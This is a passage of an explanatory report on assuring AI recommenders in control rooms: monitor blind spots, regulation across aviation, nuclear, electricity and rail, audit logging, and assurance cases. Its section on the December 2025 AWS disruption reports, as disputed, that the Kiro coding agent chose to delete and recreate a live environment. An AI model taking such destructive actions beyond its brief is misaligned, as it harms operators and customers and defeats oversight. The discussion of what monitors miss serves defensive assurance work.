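- the switch positions behind the recommendation are recent;
- enough time remains to carry out the action.

A rejection has to leave time for the fallback, so if redispatch takes eight of the 15 minutes, the rejection must come by the seventh minute. Operators must also have practised the fallback recently, because they will need it when the AI has just failed.

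Independent protection, such as the reactor's shutdown system, acts even if the recommender, the monitor and the operator are all wrong. Its value depends on how independent it is. Suppose the recommender gives dangerous advice in 1% of incidents, and the shutdown system fails in 0.44% of demands. If the two are independent, both fail in about 0.0044% of incidents. But if both read the same temperature sensor, and it is stuck at a normal value in 0.2% of incidents, that fault alone makes both fail about 45 times as often. The protection needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own way of stopping the feed. Separation also matters for security, because an attacker who can falsify the recommender's data should not thereby be able to disable the shutdown system.

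### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor catches only errors that break one of its limits. In the formaldehyde trial, a limit on the cooling-water flow would not have caught the recommender's ineffective first advice, because a flow can be reasonable without fixing the fault. On the grid, opening the coupler might bring the line down to 94% and pass all four checks, yet leave a substation dependent on a line that a maintenance crew is about to switch off.

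Improving the monitor doesn't help with wrong recommendations that break no limit. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, half of the wrong ones break a limit, and the monitor catches 90% of those. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.1%, and even a perfect monitor would only bring it down to 1%. To reduce it further, engineers have to add limits that cover the remaining errors or improve the recommender.

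A series of recommendations can also do harm even if each one passes its checks. Five switching actions may each keep the grid within its limits but together use up the options operators would need for the next fault. Checking that the grid can withstand the loss of one more component helps, but it won't show whether operators would have any way to respond afterwards.

The monitor can also miss errors in any data or models it shares with the recommender. Some monitors check the model's confidence instead of its output, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

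Harmful inaction is the hardest failure for an output monitor to catch, because there is no output to check. A recommender may crash, keep searching for a better answer, or miss the overload while the line heats up. A timer can catch some of these failures if it starts from the measured load on the line instead of a signal from the recommender. In the sixth minute, it could warn the operator that the line is still overloaded and that redispatch has to begin within a minute. It couldn't identify which power stations to call, so a list of them has to be ready before the shift begins.

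## Rules for machine learning in aviation, nuclear power, electricity and rail

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, electricity and rail all face the problem that standards written for conventional software do not suit machine learning, but they seek assurance in different ways. In aviation, the developer has to justify the trained model itself. Nuclear regulators rely more on simpler equipment that limits the damage a model can do. British electricity companies are largely free to choose their own safeguards, and North America's cyber-security standards for the grid hardly deal with AI. Most of the documents written for machine learning are proposals or advice, and the binding rules are mostly older.

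### Aviation: assurance of the model itself

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper is advisory. It sorts AI into three levels by how people and the system share the work:

- **Level 1** assists a person. At Level 1A it gathers or analyses information, and at Level 1B it supports a decision.
- **Level 2** works in a team with a person. At Level 2A it carries out tasks under the person's direction, and at Level 2B it also makes some decisions itself while the person supervises.
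- **Level 3** is advanced automation that works with little or no supervision.

The adviser in the MAHALO experiments, which proposed headings that air traffic controllers could change, would be at Level 1B. The paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for models that stop learning before approval. An adviser that kept adapting to each controller in service would therefore be outside its scope.

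EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. Operational explainability is for pilots, controllers and other users, who need timely information that is relevant to their task and detailed enough. A developer can't satisfy both groups with one explanation, because an attribution over 200 inputs may suit an engineer but not a controller who has to separate two converging aircraft.

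Conventional aviation software has to be traceable from requirement to code, which a trained network is not, so EASA replaces that link with a process called learning assurance:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the model has to work and how well it must perform in them.
2. They collect data, show that it is accurate and covers those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
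3. They choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train the model and test it on data it has not seen. They also check whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.
5. They convert the trained model into the version that will run on the real equipment.
6. They test the converted version again.
7. They check that the complete system meets the original requirements.

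The conversion in step 5 is easy to overlook. Engineers often store a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster. If this changes a load forecast from 94% to 101%, good results from the original model are weak evidence that the version operators use performs well.

The process depends heavily on step 2, because later tests can't reveal a weakness in handling emergencies that are missing from the data. The agency accepts that some risk may remain after learning assurance and explanations. The developer then has to reduce that risk by other means, such as a conventional monitor.

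In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and is meant to support AI in the parts of aviation that the Act names. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation. The second proposal matters most to an air traffic control centre, because the centre cannot determine from general specifications which existing approvals the new evidence will affect.

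EASA's slides from November 2025 show that it also moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives. This is probably more useful to designers, because it is easier to test whether controllers follow wrong headings than whether a display is ethical.

An industry committee has been writing a more detailed standard since 2019, published jointly by SAE International as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation regulator that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Such a standard is voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a way to meet a binding rule.

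Some of the supporting documents will come later. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work plan, sets targets of December 2026 for reports on human factors and information security, and June 2027 for a report on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning. The main standard may therefore not fully cover a system like the recommender in the formaldehyde plant, which learned partly from repeated trials.

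### Nuclear power: limits around the model

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) put less weight on the trained model. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), they write that no method currently exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around it. They state that the paper sets no requirements and is not guidance.

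A conventional system separates the AI from safety systems, mainly by limiting what data the AI receives and which of its outputs get through, much like the safety cage in TR 5469. The regulators also keep the older nuclear principles of diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation, so that safety never depends on a single layer. They prefer the simplest technology that can do the job, which will sometimes mean not using AI. Where failure would be severe and conventional equipment couldn't prevent the consequences, they expect AI to be very hard to justify.

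The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) consider it "impossible to gain any significant assurance of an AI system's safety from testing alone". This is convincing for a reactor protection function that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, because showing this by testing would take some 30,000 independent tests without a failure. It seems too strong for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model forecasts load accurately in cases like those tested.

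The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions, according to how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself:

| | AI informs a person | AI acts with little or no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Region 3 | Region 4 |

People can verify an output in region 3 before anyone acts on it, while in region 4 verification may be technically possible but take too long. The grid recommender that proposes opening a coupler would therefore be in region 3 only if the operator can check the proposal in the six minutes available. That is realistic if a separate load calculation is ready to run. Otherwise the recommender is closer to region 4, even though the operator still presses the button.

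Even a low-risk use of AI can add to the demands on safety equipment. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC find no specific standard for an AI system that supports decisions in a reactor's control room. They would expect the company to identify the existing standards that fit, such as those for control rooms and safety software, and then analyse the gaps. For example, a software standard might require reviewers to follow the design, which they cannot do for a neural network. The company could show operators the result of a conventional calculation beside the AI's advice and give them a rule for when the two disagree. The calculation would have to meet the standard in full.

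The regulators are also concerned that operators may trust AI too readily. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment, and they learn to trust their gauges because a faulty reading is usually easy to notice. They could extend that trust to an AI forecast on the same panel without good reason. The regulators suggest showing the AI's uncertainty and adding alarms for doubtful performance. They do not make safety depend on explanations, because they consider it infeasible at present to explain clearly how an AI system's output relates to its inputs.

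Evidence that a model works may no longer apply after the model is moved or retrained. In one example, a company takes a camera system trained to detect fire in an auxiliary building and installs it in a room with safety equipment. The system still has to detect fire, but the lighting, the equipment and the consequences of a missed fire may all be different. Retraining can correct a model that has drifted, but it can also introduce new biases.

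The American regulator's later work has not produced a separate AI rule for control rooms. NRC staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. The NRC also has a joint project with France and Germany on software that reads reports of nuclear events. The project may help inspectors find patterns in old incidents, but it concerns the regulators' own use of AI, so plants will learn little from it about how to validate a recommender.

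### Electricity: advice in Britain, older binding rules in North America

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published the second version of its AI guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, in May 2026. The guidance describes good practice and is advisory, while network companies' licence conditions remain binding. Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework suitable for AI. If a recommender contributed to a blackout, enforcement would therefore rest on the licence and other law, not on the guidance.

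Ofgem's view of AI is similar to that of the nuclear regulators. It considers that the uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible to determine, and that the surrounding system will probably provide much of the reliability. Companies should test both, work out how they could fail, and monitor them for drift. For an independent comparison, they can use a conventional system or a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant. They should also consider whether staff will lose skills, and whether operators will trust the AI too much or too little.

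Tests can't reveal every fault in complex software, whether it is AI or conventional. The guidance therefore overstates the difference when it says that people may be able to fully test and explain other software but can't do so for AI.

The new version contains more on explanation. Ofgem wants companies to keep records of the basis for AI decisions, detailed enough for others to review the inputs and, where necessary, check the processing. Users should be able to escalate decisions that look wrong, biased or opaque. But the records and explanations only have to be proportionate to the risk, and the main text gives no thresholds. Two companies could therefore install the same recommender and reasonably disagree about whether a forecast and a log are enough.

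For black-box models, the regulator suggests checking the output against reliable data, research or expert knowledge. The company then decides whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. It has much more discretion than an aircraft manufacturer, which needs an authority to approve its design.

Ofgem also has a commercial reason to want explanations, because AI in grid management can influence which companies are paid to supply or shift energy. The regulator states that network companies have a duty to be transparent about their adjustments. A generating company that repeatedly loses business because of an AI's recommendations could ask why, even if the grid stayed secure.

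More detailed expectations may follow. Ofgem planned to decide on a technical sandbox in June 2026 and to issue a call for input on AI assurance in the summer. The sandbox would let companies test AI in a controlled setting before live use. Ofgem also runs an AI Reg Lab, where companies can discuss difficult cases. According to the Association of Meter Operators' *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, the lab found, among other things, that people and organisations must remain accountable for important decisions however much they automate, and that riskier applications need more validation and oversight.

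NERC, a reliability organisation, writes binding standards for North American grid operators. A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, notes that almost all of NERC's cyber-security standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. They still apply to the computers on which an AI system runs. Broadly, they cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that recommends responses to live overloads could easily meet that test, while a day-ahead planning tool probably would not. NERC has also published an advisory white paper on AI in real-time operations.

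The most recent binding change does little for AI assurance. In March 2026 the American energy regulator approved 11 revised cyber-security standards so that grid companies can adopt virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several separate simulated ones (Federal Register, 2026). Virtualization might make it easier to run a test copy of a recommender beside the live system, but the revisions don't set how accurate the recommender must be.

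Grid operators are still interested in using such tools, but companies that try them have to set most of the acceptance criteria themselves. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision support that would give control-room staff real-time recommendations.

### Rail: integrity levels and a train that can stop

European rail software follows EN 50716, a 2023 standard that replaced separate standards for signalling and trains. It grades software by integrity level much as IEC 61508 does, so the same obstacles apply to trained models. EN 50128, the older signalling standard, recommended against, at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, using AI to correct faults. EN 50716 is binding where a law, an approval or a contract requires it.

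In rail, machine learning is most attractive for tasks that conventional signalling doesn't perform. The German research project safe.trAIn, for example, worked on AI that detects people and obstacles in front of driverless regional trains. On most lines, only the driver watches for these hazards. Conventional train protection can still enforce speed limits and keep trains apart, whatever the detector does.

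A train can usually brake when the detector is unsure, but frequent braking causes other problems. If a detector examined ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million, each train would make an unnecessary stop about every 28 hours of running. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 18 hours a day, would make about 65 such stops a day. Passengers stuck between stations sometimes climb down on to the track, so the developer has to limit false alarms as well as missed obstacles.

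### The four sectors compared

| Sector and source | Role allowed to AI | Explanation | Validation | Human role | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA's concept paper (advisory) and NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | Assistance and teamwork, Levels 1 and 2 | Separate information for engineers and for users in operation | Learning assurance, from the data to the installed model | Depends on the level; design must address over-reliance | Model fixed at approval; a retrained model needs new evidence |
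| Nuclear: CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (advisory) | No fixed limit, but more scrutiny as consequences and autonomy increase | No set form; modular design may help | Existing nuclear standards, a gap analysis and limits around the AI | Trained staff who can monitor the AI and take over | Monitoring for drift; careful evaluation of retraining |
| British electricity: Ofgem (advisory) | No fixed limit | Proportionate to the risk | Proportionate tests of the AI and the wider system | Oversight from the earliest stage | Change control and regular review |
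| North American electricity: NERC's cyber-security standards (binding) | No AI-specific limit | No AI-specific duty | Security controls, but no test of the AI's accuracy | Access only for authorised staff | Controlled changes and checks that security still works |
| Rail: EN 50716 (binding where law, approval or contract requires it) | No separate scheme of AI roles | Traceable requirements and a reviewable design | Stricter techniques at higher integrity levels | Mostly a matter for operating rules | Analysis of a change's effects, then renewed checks |

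### The grid recommender under two sets of rules

EASA has no authority over power grids, but its scheme shows what evidence a grid company could ask for. Its guidance is written for machine learning, so it would cover a version of the recommender that learned from past and simulated grid states, but not one that only searches by calculation. The learned version is a Level 1B system because it leaves the decision to the operator. If pressing "accept" made the software open the coupler, Level 2A would fit better.

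The company would first have to state the recommender's operating envelope and show that the training data cover it. Suppose it has 60,000 training cases, but the coupler at the next substation is out for maintenance in only 150, all of them in summer. The company would then have no data on the same maintenance in winter, and would have to simulate more cases or exclude that situation from the recommender's use.

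Engineers would next test the model's stability. If the model recommends a different coupler when the measured load changes from 118% to 117%, they need to find out whether both choices are good or the model is unreliable near that point. They would repeat the accuracy and stability tests on the version installed in the control room. The operator's screen would need to show a timely explanation, and a warning when conditions leave the tested range. Engineers would need a separate way to investigate why the model recommended that coupler.

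In Britain, Ofgem's guidance is that companies should weigh the benefits and risks of AI against those of conventional technology. AI may be hard to justify for this recommender, because optimisers that search by calculation already exist and are easier to check. Learning assurance starts after the developer has chosen machine learning, so a company could complete it without making that comparison.

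Ofgem's guidance would also lead the company to look for market effects. Suppose the recommender favours redispatch at one generator's power stations whenever the coupler is unavailable, because old records contain many such decisions. Every recommendation might relieve the overload and the model could pass its accuracy tests, but the company would still need records to explain the preference to other generators and to show that the system was not distorting competition. Environmental impact is one of Ofgem's four concerns and also appears among EASA's objectives, so the two differ less on this point than it may seem.

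Ofgem's main text does not specify tests of data coverage, stability or the installed version. A British company might decide that proportionate testing includes all three, but it could also omit one and still follow the guidance in good faith.

The gap is clearest when a supplier replaces the model. Under NERC's cyber-security standards in North America, the company would have to control the change and check that its security protections still work. Suppose the new model comes from the right supplier, is installed by an authorised person and passes every security check, but its typical forecasting error is eight percentage points instead of two. When it forecasts a load of 94%, the actual load could now be 102%, which would overload the line. The security checks would not detect this, but learning assurance would require the company to measure the new model's error before anyone used it.

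### Hazards or history

Some of the differences follow from what happens when people switch off the equipment. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop, so simple protection systems can force both into a safer state even if an AI system fails. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, which gives aviation regulators a stronger reason to demand evidence about each component. This reason is weaker for a Level 1 adviser, because a pilot can ignore its advice and keep flying.

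Differences in hazards do not fully explain the differences in rules between sectors. An electricity grid, like an aircraft in flight, cannot be made safe simply by stopping it, as a train often can, because disconnecting lines or customers can itself do harm. Yet neither Ofgem nor NERC requires anything as detailed as aviation's learning assurance.

The history of the regulators explains part of this. Ofgem's main objective is to protect energy consumers, so its guidance covers pricing, privacy and fair markets as well as safety. Congress provided for enforceable reliability standards after the North American blackout of 2003, long before LLMs were proposed for control rooms. Aviation authorities, by contrast, already approved designs before use, and EASA could adapt that process to trained models.

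An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of learning assurance over hundreds of identical aircraft. Every grid is different, and a grid company that adds a power line may have to repeat much of the work for a single control room. A recommender that calculates power flows would require less repeated work, because engineers could update its grid model without retraining it.

The three nuclear regulators deal with similar hazards under different laws, so they can be roughly compared. They agree on simplicity, separation and human factors, but each reserves the right to reject an AI system that another has accepted. Perhaps they share concerns because the hazards are similar, but accept different proof because their legal traditions differ. The evidence for this is weak, since regulators can easily agree on principles that aren't binding.

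The less demanding rules in electricity are therefore not a good reason for a grid company to collect less evidence. Some of aviation's checks would also take little effort to adopt. For example, one computer could run 3,000 stored cases through the installed version of the recommender in just over four days, at two minutes per case.

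## Records for audit and investigation

A company can run past cases through a new version of a recommender only if someone saved them. An investigator needs similar records after an incident. A log records what happened, and an explanation gives a reason for the model's answer. An audit is an independent check against a stated criterion, for example that a monitor approved every recommendation before an operator saw it.

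An investigator can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the operator with the line at 118% opened the coupler, the load rose instead of falling, and the line tripped. A log may show that the recommender proposed the coupler at 14:02 and the operator accepted at 14:07, but not why the model chose it. A photograph of the screen may preserve the explanation that two lines further north had spare capacity, but if nobody saved the readings, the investigator can't check whether those lines had it. An auditor may have confirmed from staff files that everyone on shift had the required training, but that check doesn't cover this recommendation.

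An audit trail consists of protected records from which people can later reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and use.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it would help to establish in the coupler case |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each reading | Whether the load and switch positions were current |
| Version of the model and, for an LLM, of its prompt (the instructions it receives) | Whether the company had tested this version |
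| Retrieved documents | Whether an LLM worked from an outdated switching procedure |
| Settings | How long the software could search, or how much randomness the LLM's answers contained |
| Full output | What the system recommended, and what it ranked second |
| Explanation as displayed | What the operator could have known at the time |
| Monitor result | Which limits the monitor checked, and when |
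| Operator's response and stated reason | Whether the operator accepted, changed or refused the advice, and on what grounds |

Recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. In 2006, the overloaded line tripped two seconds after E.ON's dispatchers switched the coupler. If the clocks in the control room and the substation had been three seconds apart, the records could have shown the trip first, making the switching look harmless.

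The record needs to include a copy of each document the AI retrieved, because a link may lead to a newer edition by the time anyone investigates. It also needs to include the explanation as it appeared on screen, since the software may have computed five reasons but had room to show only two.

Storage limits rarely justify keeping less data. A snapshot of 20,000 measurements at eight bytes each takes 160 kilobytes. Saving one every ten seconds would take about 500 gigabytes a year, and even three times that would fit on an ordinary disk.

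Some of the records investigators need are kept outside the control room. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information they need into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access (including records of changes), and information about the tools an agent used. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU AI Act, adds identifiers for the training data and the training run. Engineers can use these identifiers to trace a bad answer back to the model's training data.

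The operator's response is easy to leave out of the records because the AI software doesn't produce it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This seems right for a system that recommends actions, since the log would show "coupler opened 14:07" whether the operator checked the load calculation or pressed "accept" without reading.

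### Why a rerun cannot replace the original answer

An investigator who has the inputs but not the output might try to recover the output by running the model again. This often fails with an LLM because its answers vary randomly. Suppose an LLM gives a wrong diagnosis one time in five for a certain set of inputs. Five reruns have a 33% chance of all giving the right diagnosis, and the investigator might then wrongly conclude that the operator had good advice. A wrong answer from a rerun shows only that the model can make that mistake, not that the operator saw it.

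Turning off an LLM's randomness helps to reproduce its advice but may not be enough. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. The order inside an LLM can depend on how many other requests the hardware is handling. If two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may change as a result. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version that gave the advice.

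A grid optimiser has a milder form of this problem. If it searches for a fixed time, it may test fewer settings on a busy computer than on an idle one and so recommend different settings.

Reruns are still useful for finding out what affects the answer, as in the earlier test with the note about pump 3. The company therefore has to keep the original output as a record of what the operator saw, and the original inputs for use in reruns.

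### Logging law and standards

The EU AI Act's logging rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers of AI for infrastructure have to work out which events are relevant, so two vendors could reasonably produce quite different logs.

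Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the text in its marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Deployers have the same duty under Article 26(6), according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If only the LLM supplier holds the record of what its model received and returned, that record may fall outside both duties, which cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's own control. A grid operator should therefore cover this record in its contract with the supplier.

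Six months is a short time to keep logs when incidents are rare. A grid with 20 serious overloads a year would have about ten in its logs. If the recommender were wrong in 5% of cases, there would be a 60% chance that the logs contained no errors. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may find a full description of the system but no record of what it did. "A period that suits the purpose" can be longer than six months, and probably should be for a grid recommender.

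In the maintenance system example from CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance, the audit trail covers all the AI system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The agencies want companies to be able to track AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. If an agent works through a supervisor's account, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent or the supervisor opened a breaker. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce.

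An international standard for these logs, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is nearly finished. It describes common capabilities, requirements and a way of organising the information. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and a standards catalogue still listed it at that stage in September.

A related European standard is further behind. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was a draft going to national standards bodies for comment. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft refers to the international standard and covers which events deployers should be able to monitor. If the European Union formally recognises it, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the logging duties it covers. A catalogue entry for the European edition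 of ISO/IEC 24970 (2025) gave June 2027 as the forecast publication date. That would leave vendors less than six months before the high-risk duties begin in December.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In December 2025, a disruption hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Outsiders still can't establish the role of Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent that can change live systems. The disrupted service helps customers track their cloud costs, so no essential service failed, but a similar dispute over an AI tool's role could follow an incident on a power grid.

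According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes the account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", according to The Decoder, and Amazon said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

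The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that the company said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. There may therefore have been a second incident that Amazon does not count as an AWS disruption.

Both accounts of the main event could be largely true. Kiro may have chosen the deletion, and the permissions may have allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but it is unclear whether a person would have chosen to. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help under either account.

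| Disputed point | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the engineer asked for the deletion or for something smaller | The engineer's instructions to Kiro, word for word |
| Whether anyone approved the deletion | Kiro's requests for approval as displayed, the replies, and the approval settings |
| Whether Kiro or the engineer issued the commands | A command log with a separate identity for Kiro |
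| Whether the permissions were wrong beforehand | The history of the role's settings, and the rule on what it should have allowed |
| Whether an engineer would have done the same | The usual procedure for that change, and records of similar changes made without AI |
| Whether there was a second event | The incident register for the period |

The approval record is probably the most important. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If the engineer approved a request that clearly described the deletion, Amazon's account becomes much stronger. If the request showed only "apply changes", the engineer may not have known what Kiro was about to do. If someone had switched the requests off, investigators would need to find out who did it and whether company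 rules allowed it. Kiro's written reasoning would be weaker evidence, because it might not accurately describe what determined the choice.

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, according to TechRadar. Publishing it would help, but outsiders would still need the underlying records, because Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in what the report concludes. Outsiders also can't check what the newspaper's unnamed sources saw.

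Even with complete records, people might disagree about whether to classify an event as an AI incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that AI incidents remain hard to distinguish from other security incidents. For example, an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user. An incident register does not need a single label if it records separately what the agent chose, what the permissions allowed and who reviewed the change.

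### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. An investigator who knows that opening the coupler tripped the line will look for the outdated switch position and find it quickly. The operator had to notice it among hundreds of values, with no reason to suspect that one in particular.

Saved screens let the company judge an operator's decision more fairly. It can show ten operators from other shifts what their colleague saw, without revealing the outcome, and mix in screens from incidents that ended well. If eight of the ten accept the AI's recommendation, the original operator probably made an ordinary decision, and the company should look for the problem in the screen, the data or the training.

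Operators should record their reasons when they make a decision, because hindsight also affects their memory. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "matches own calculation" or "no time to check", takes a second or two. Operators can add details after the incident in a separate timestamped entry that leaves the first one unchanged.

If managers use these records for discipline, operators may also become defensive and choose the reason that looks best. According to the Commission's page on Article 26, an employer has to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That would be a good time to agree who may read the reasons and for what purpose.

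Investigators also need records of successes, so they can check whether a suspected cause is more common in failures. For example, if switch positions were out of date in three of five failures and 300 of 500 successes, the rate is 60% in both groups, so the comparison doesn't suggest that outdated positions caused the failures.

### Supplier secrets and attackers

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that developers and deployers may hold information that others lack, such as a model's written reasoning, and that some of it is sensitive or proprietary. Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets authorities demand access to logs under the provider's control, subject to confidentiality. A grid company's own investigator does not have that right, so they need a contract that gives access to the model version, the prompt and the relevant logs. The supplier can reasonably insist that the investigator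 work on its premises or sign a confidentiality agreement.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, can help if the supplier refuses to hand over the model. It is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the grid company records the hash when it installs the model, an investigator can check whether the file the supplier later provides is the same one. This works less well for a model on the supplier's servers, because the hash of a stored file doesn't prove that the servers were running that file during the incident.

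Detailed logs are also valuable to attackers. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams, asset lists and safety information keep their value for a long time, and that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage. A recommender's log might be even more useful to them, because it would show which couplers relieve which lines and what the monitor missed.

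Deleting the logs early would reduce the risk of a leak, but investigators would lose evidence they may need. The company can instead send the logs over a one-way link to storage separate from the control system, and give each person access only to the parts they need. For example, an engineer studying how often operators reject the AI's advice doesn't need the map of the grid.

An attacker may also want to change a log. Companies can make changes detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. Altering an old entry breaks the match with the next one, so an attacker would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. Keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, perhaps with the regulator, would expose this recalculation. None of this helps if the attacker falsified the sensor readings before they reached the log, so investigators still need independent measurements,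 such as those stored in the protection relays.

### Who should do the audit

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of infrastructure AI check their own compliance under the EU AI Act, but the Commission can change this without a new law. It would have to consider how well self-checking prevents harm and whether certification bodies have enough capacity.

A grid company that wants an independent audit today can choose its auditor using the conditions the Act sets for certification bodies. In the text published by Osborne Clarke, such a body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. An engineer who advised the company on what to log would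 therefore be a poor choice to audit whether the logs are adequate.

Even under these conditions, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because the company chooses and pays them. The company can reduce the pressure on the auditor by having them report to the board or the regulator instead of the manager responsible for the recommender, and by agreeing in advance not to suppress an unfavourable report.

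An independent auditor, rather than the company, also has to choose which records to examine. Suppose that in 10 of 500 recommendations the operator's stated reason contradicts the data on the screen. A company that picks 30 cases for the auditor can leave out all ten. A random sample of 30 has a 46% chance of including at least one, and a random sample of about 130 has a 95% chance. Software can check all 500 records for missing entries, so the auditor can focus on whether the operators' reasons make sense.

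## A worked assurance case for an AI recommendation system

An auditor can confirm that operators follow a company's rules without knowing whether those rules make its recommender acceptable to use. The company needs an assurance case to argue that they do. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

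According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988. Under this approach, regulators set goals and companies have to show how they meet them, because detailed rules can fall behind fast-changing technology.

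### Drawing the argument and the doubts

Companies used to write safety arguments almost entirely as prose, which was often unclear and badly structured, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of research at the University of York. Researchers there developed GSN in the early 1990s to draw the argument as a diagram:

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
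| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The recommended switching overloads no other line |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each kind of overload |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of 1,000 simulated overloads |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope of a claim, or a definition | Only one line has tripped |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the case does not support | The line ratings are correct |
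| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why these kinds of overload cover the use |

A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

Reviewers can also add their doubts to the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from the counter-evidence to the element it challenges, and a cross marks an element that the challenge has defeated. The arrow has to point at the right element. Suppose the 1,000 simulations were sound, but the company has since built a new power line. The results are still correct for the old grid, but they no longer support a claim about today's grid. If a reviewer crosses out the results instead of the link to the claim, engineers may rerun the same simulations on the old grid model.

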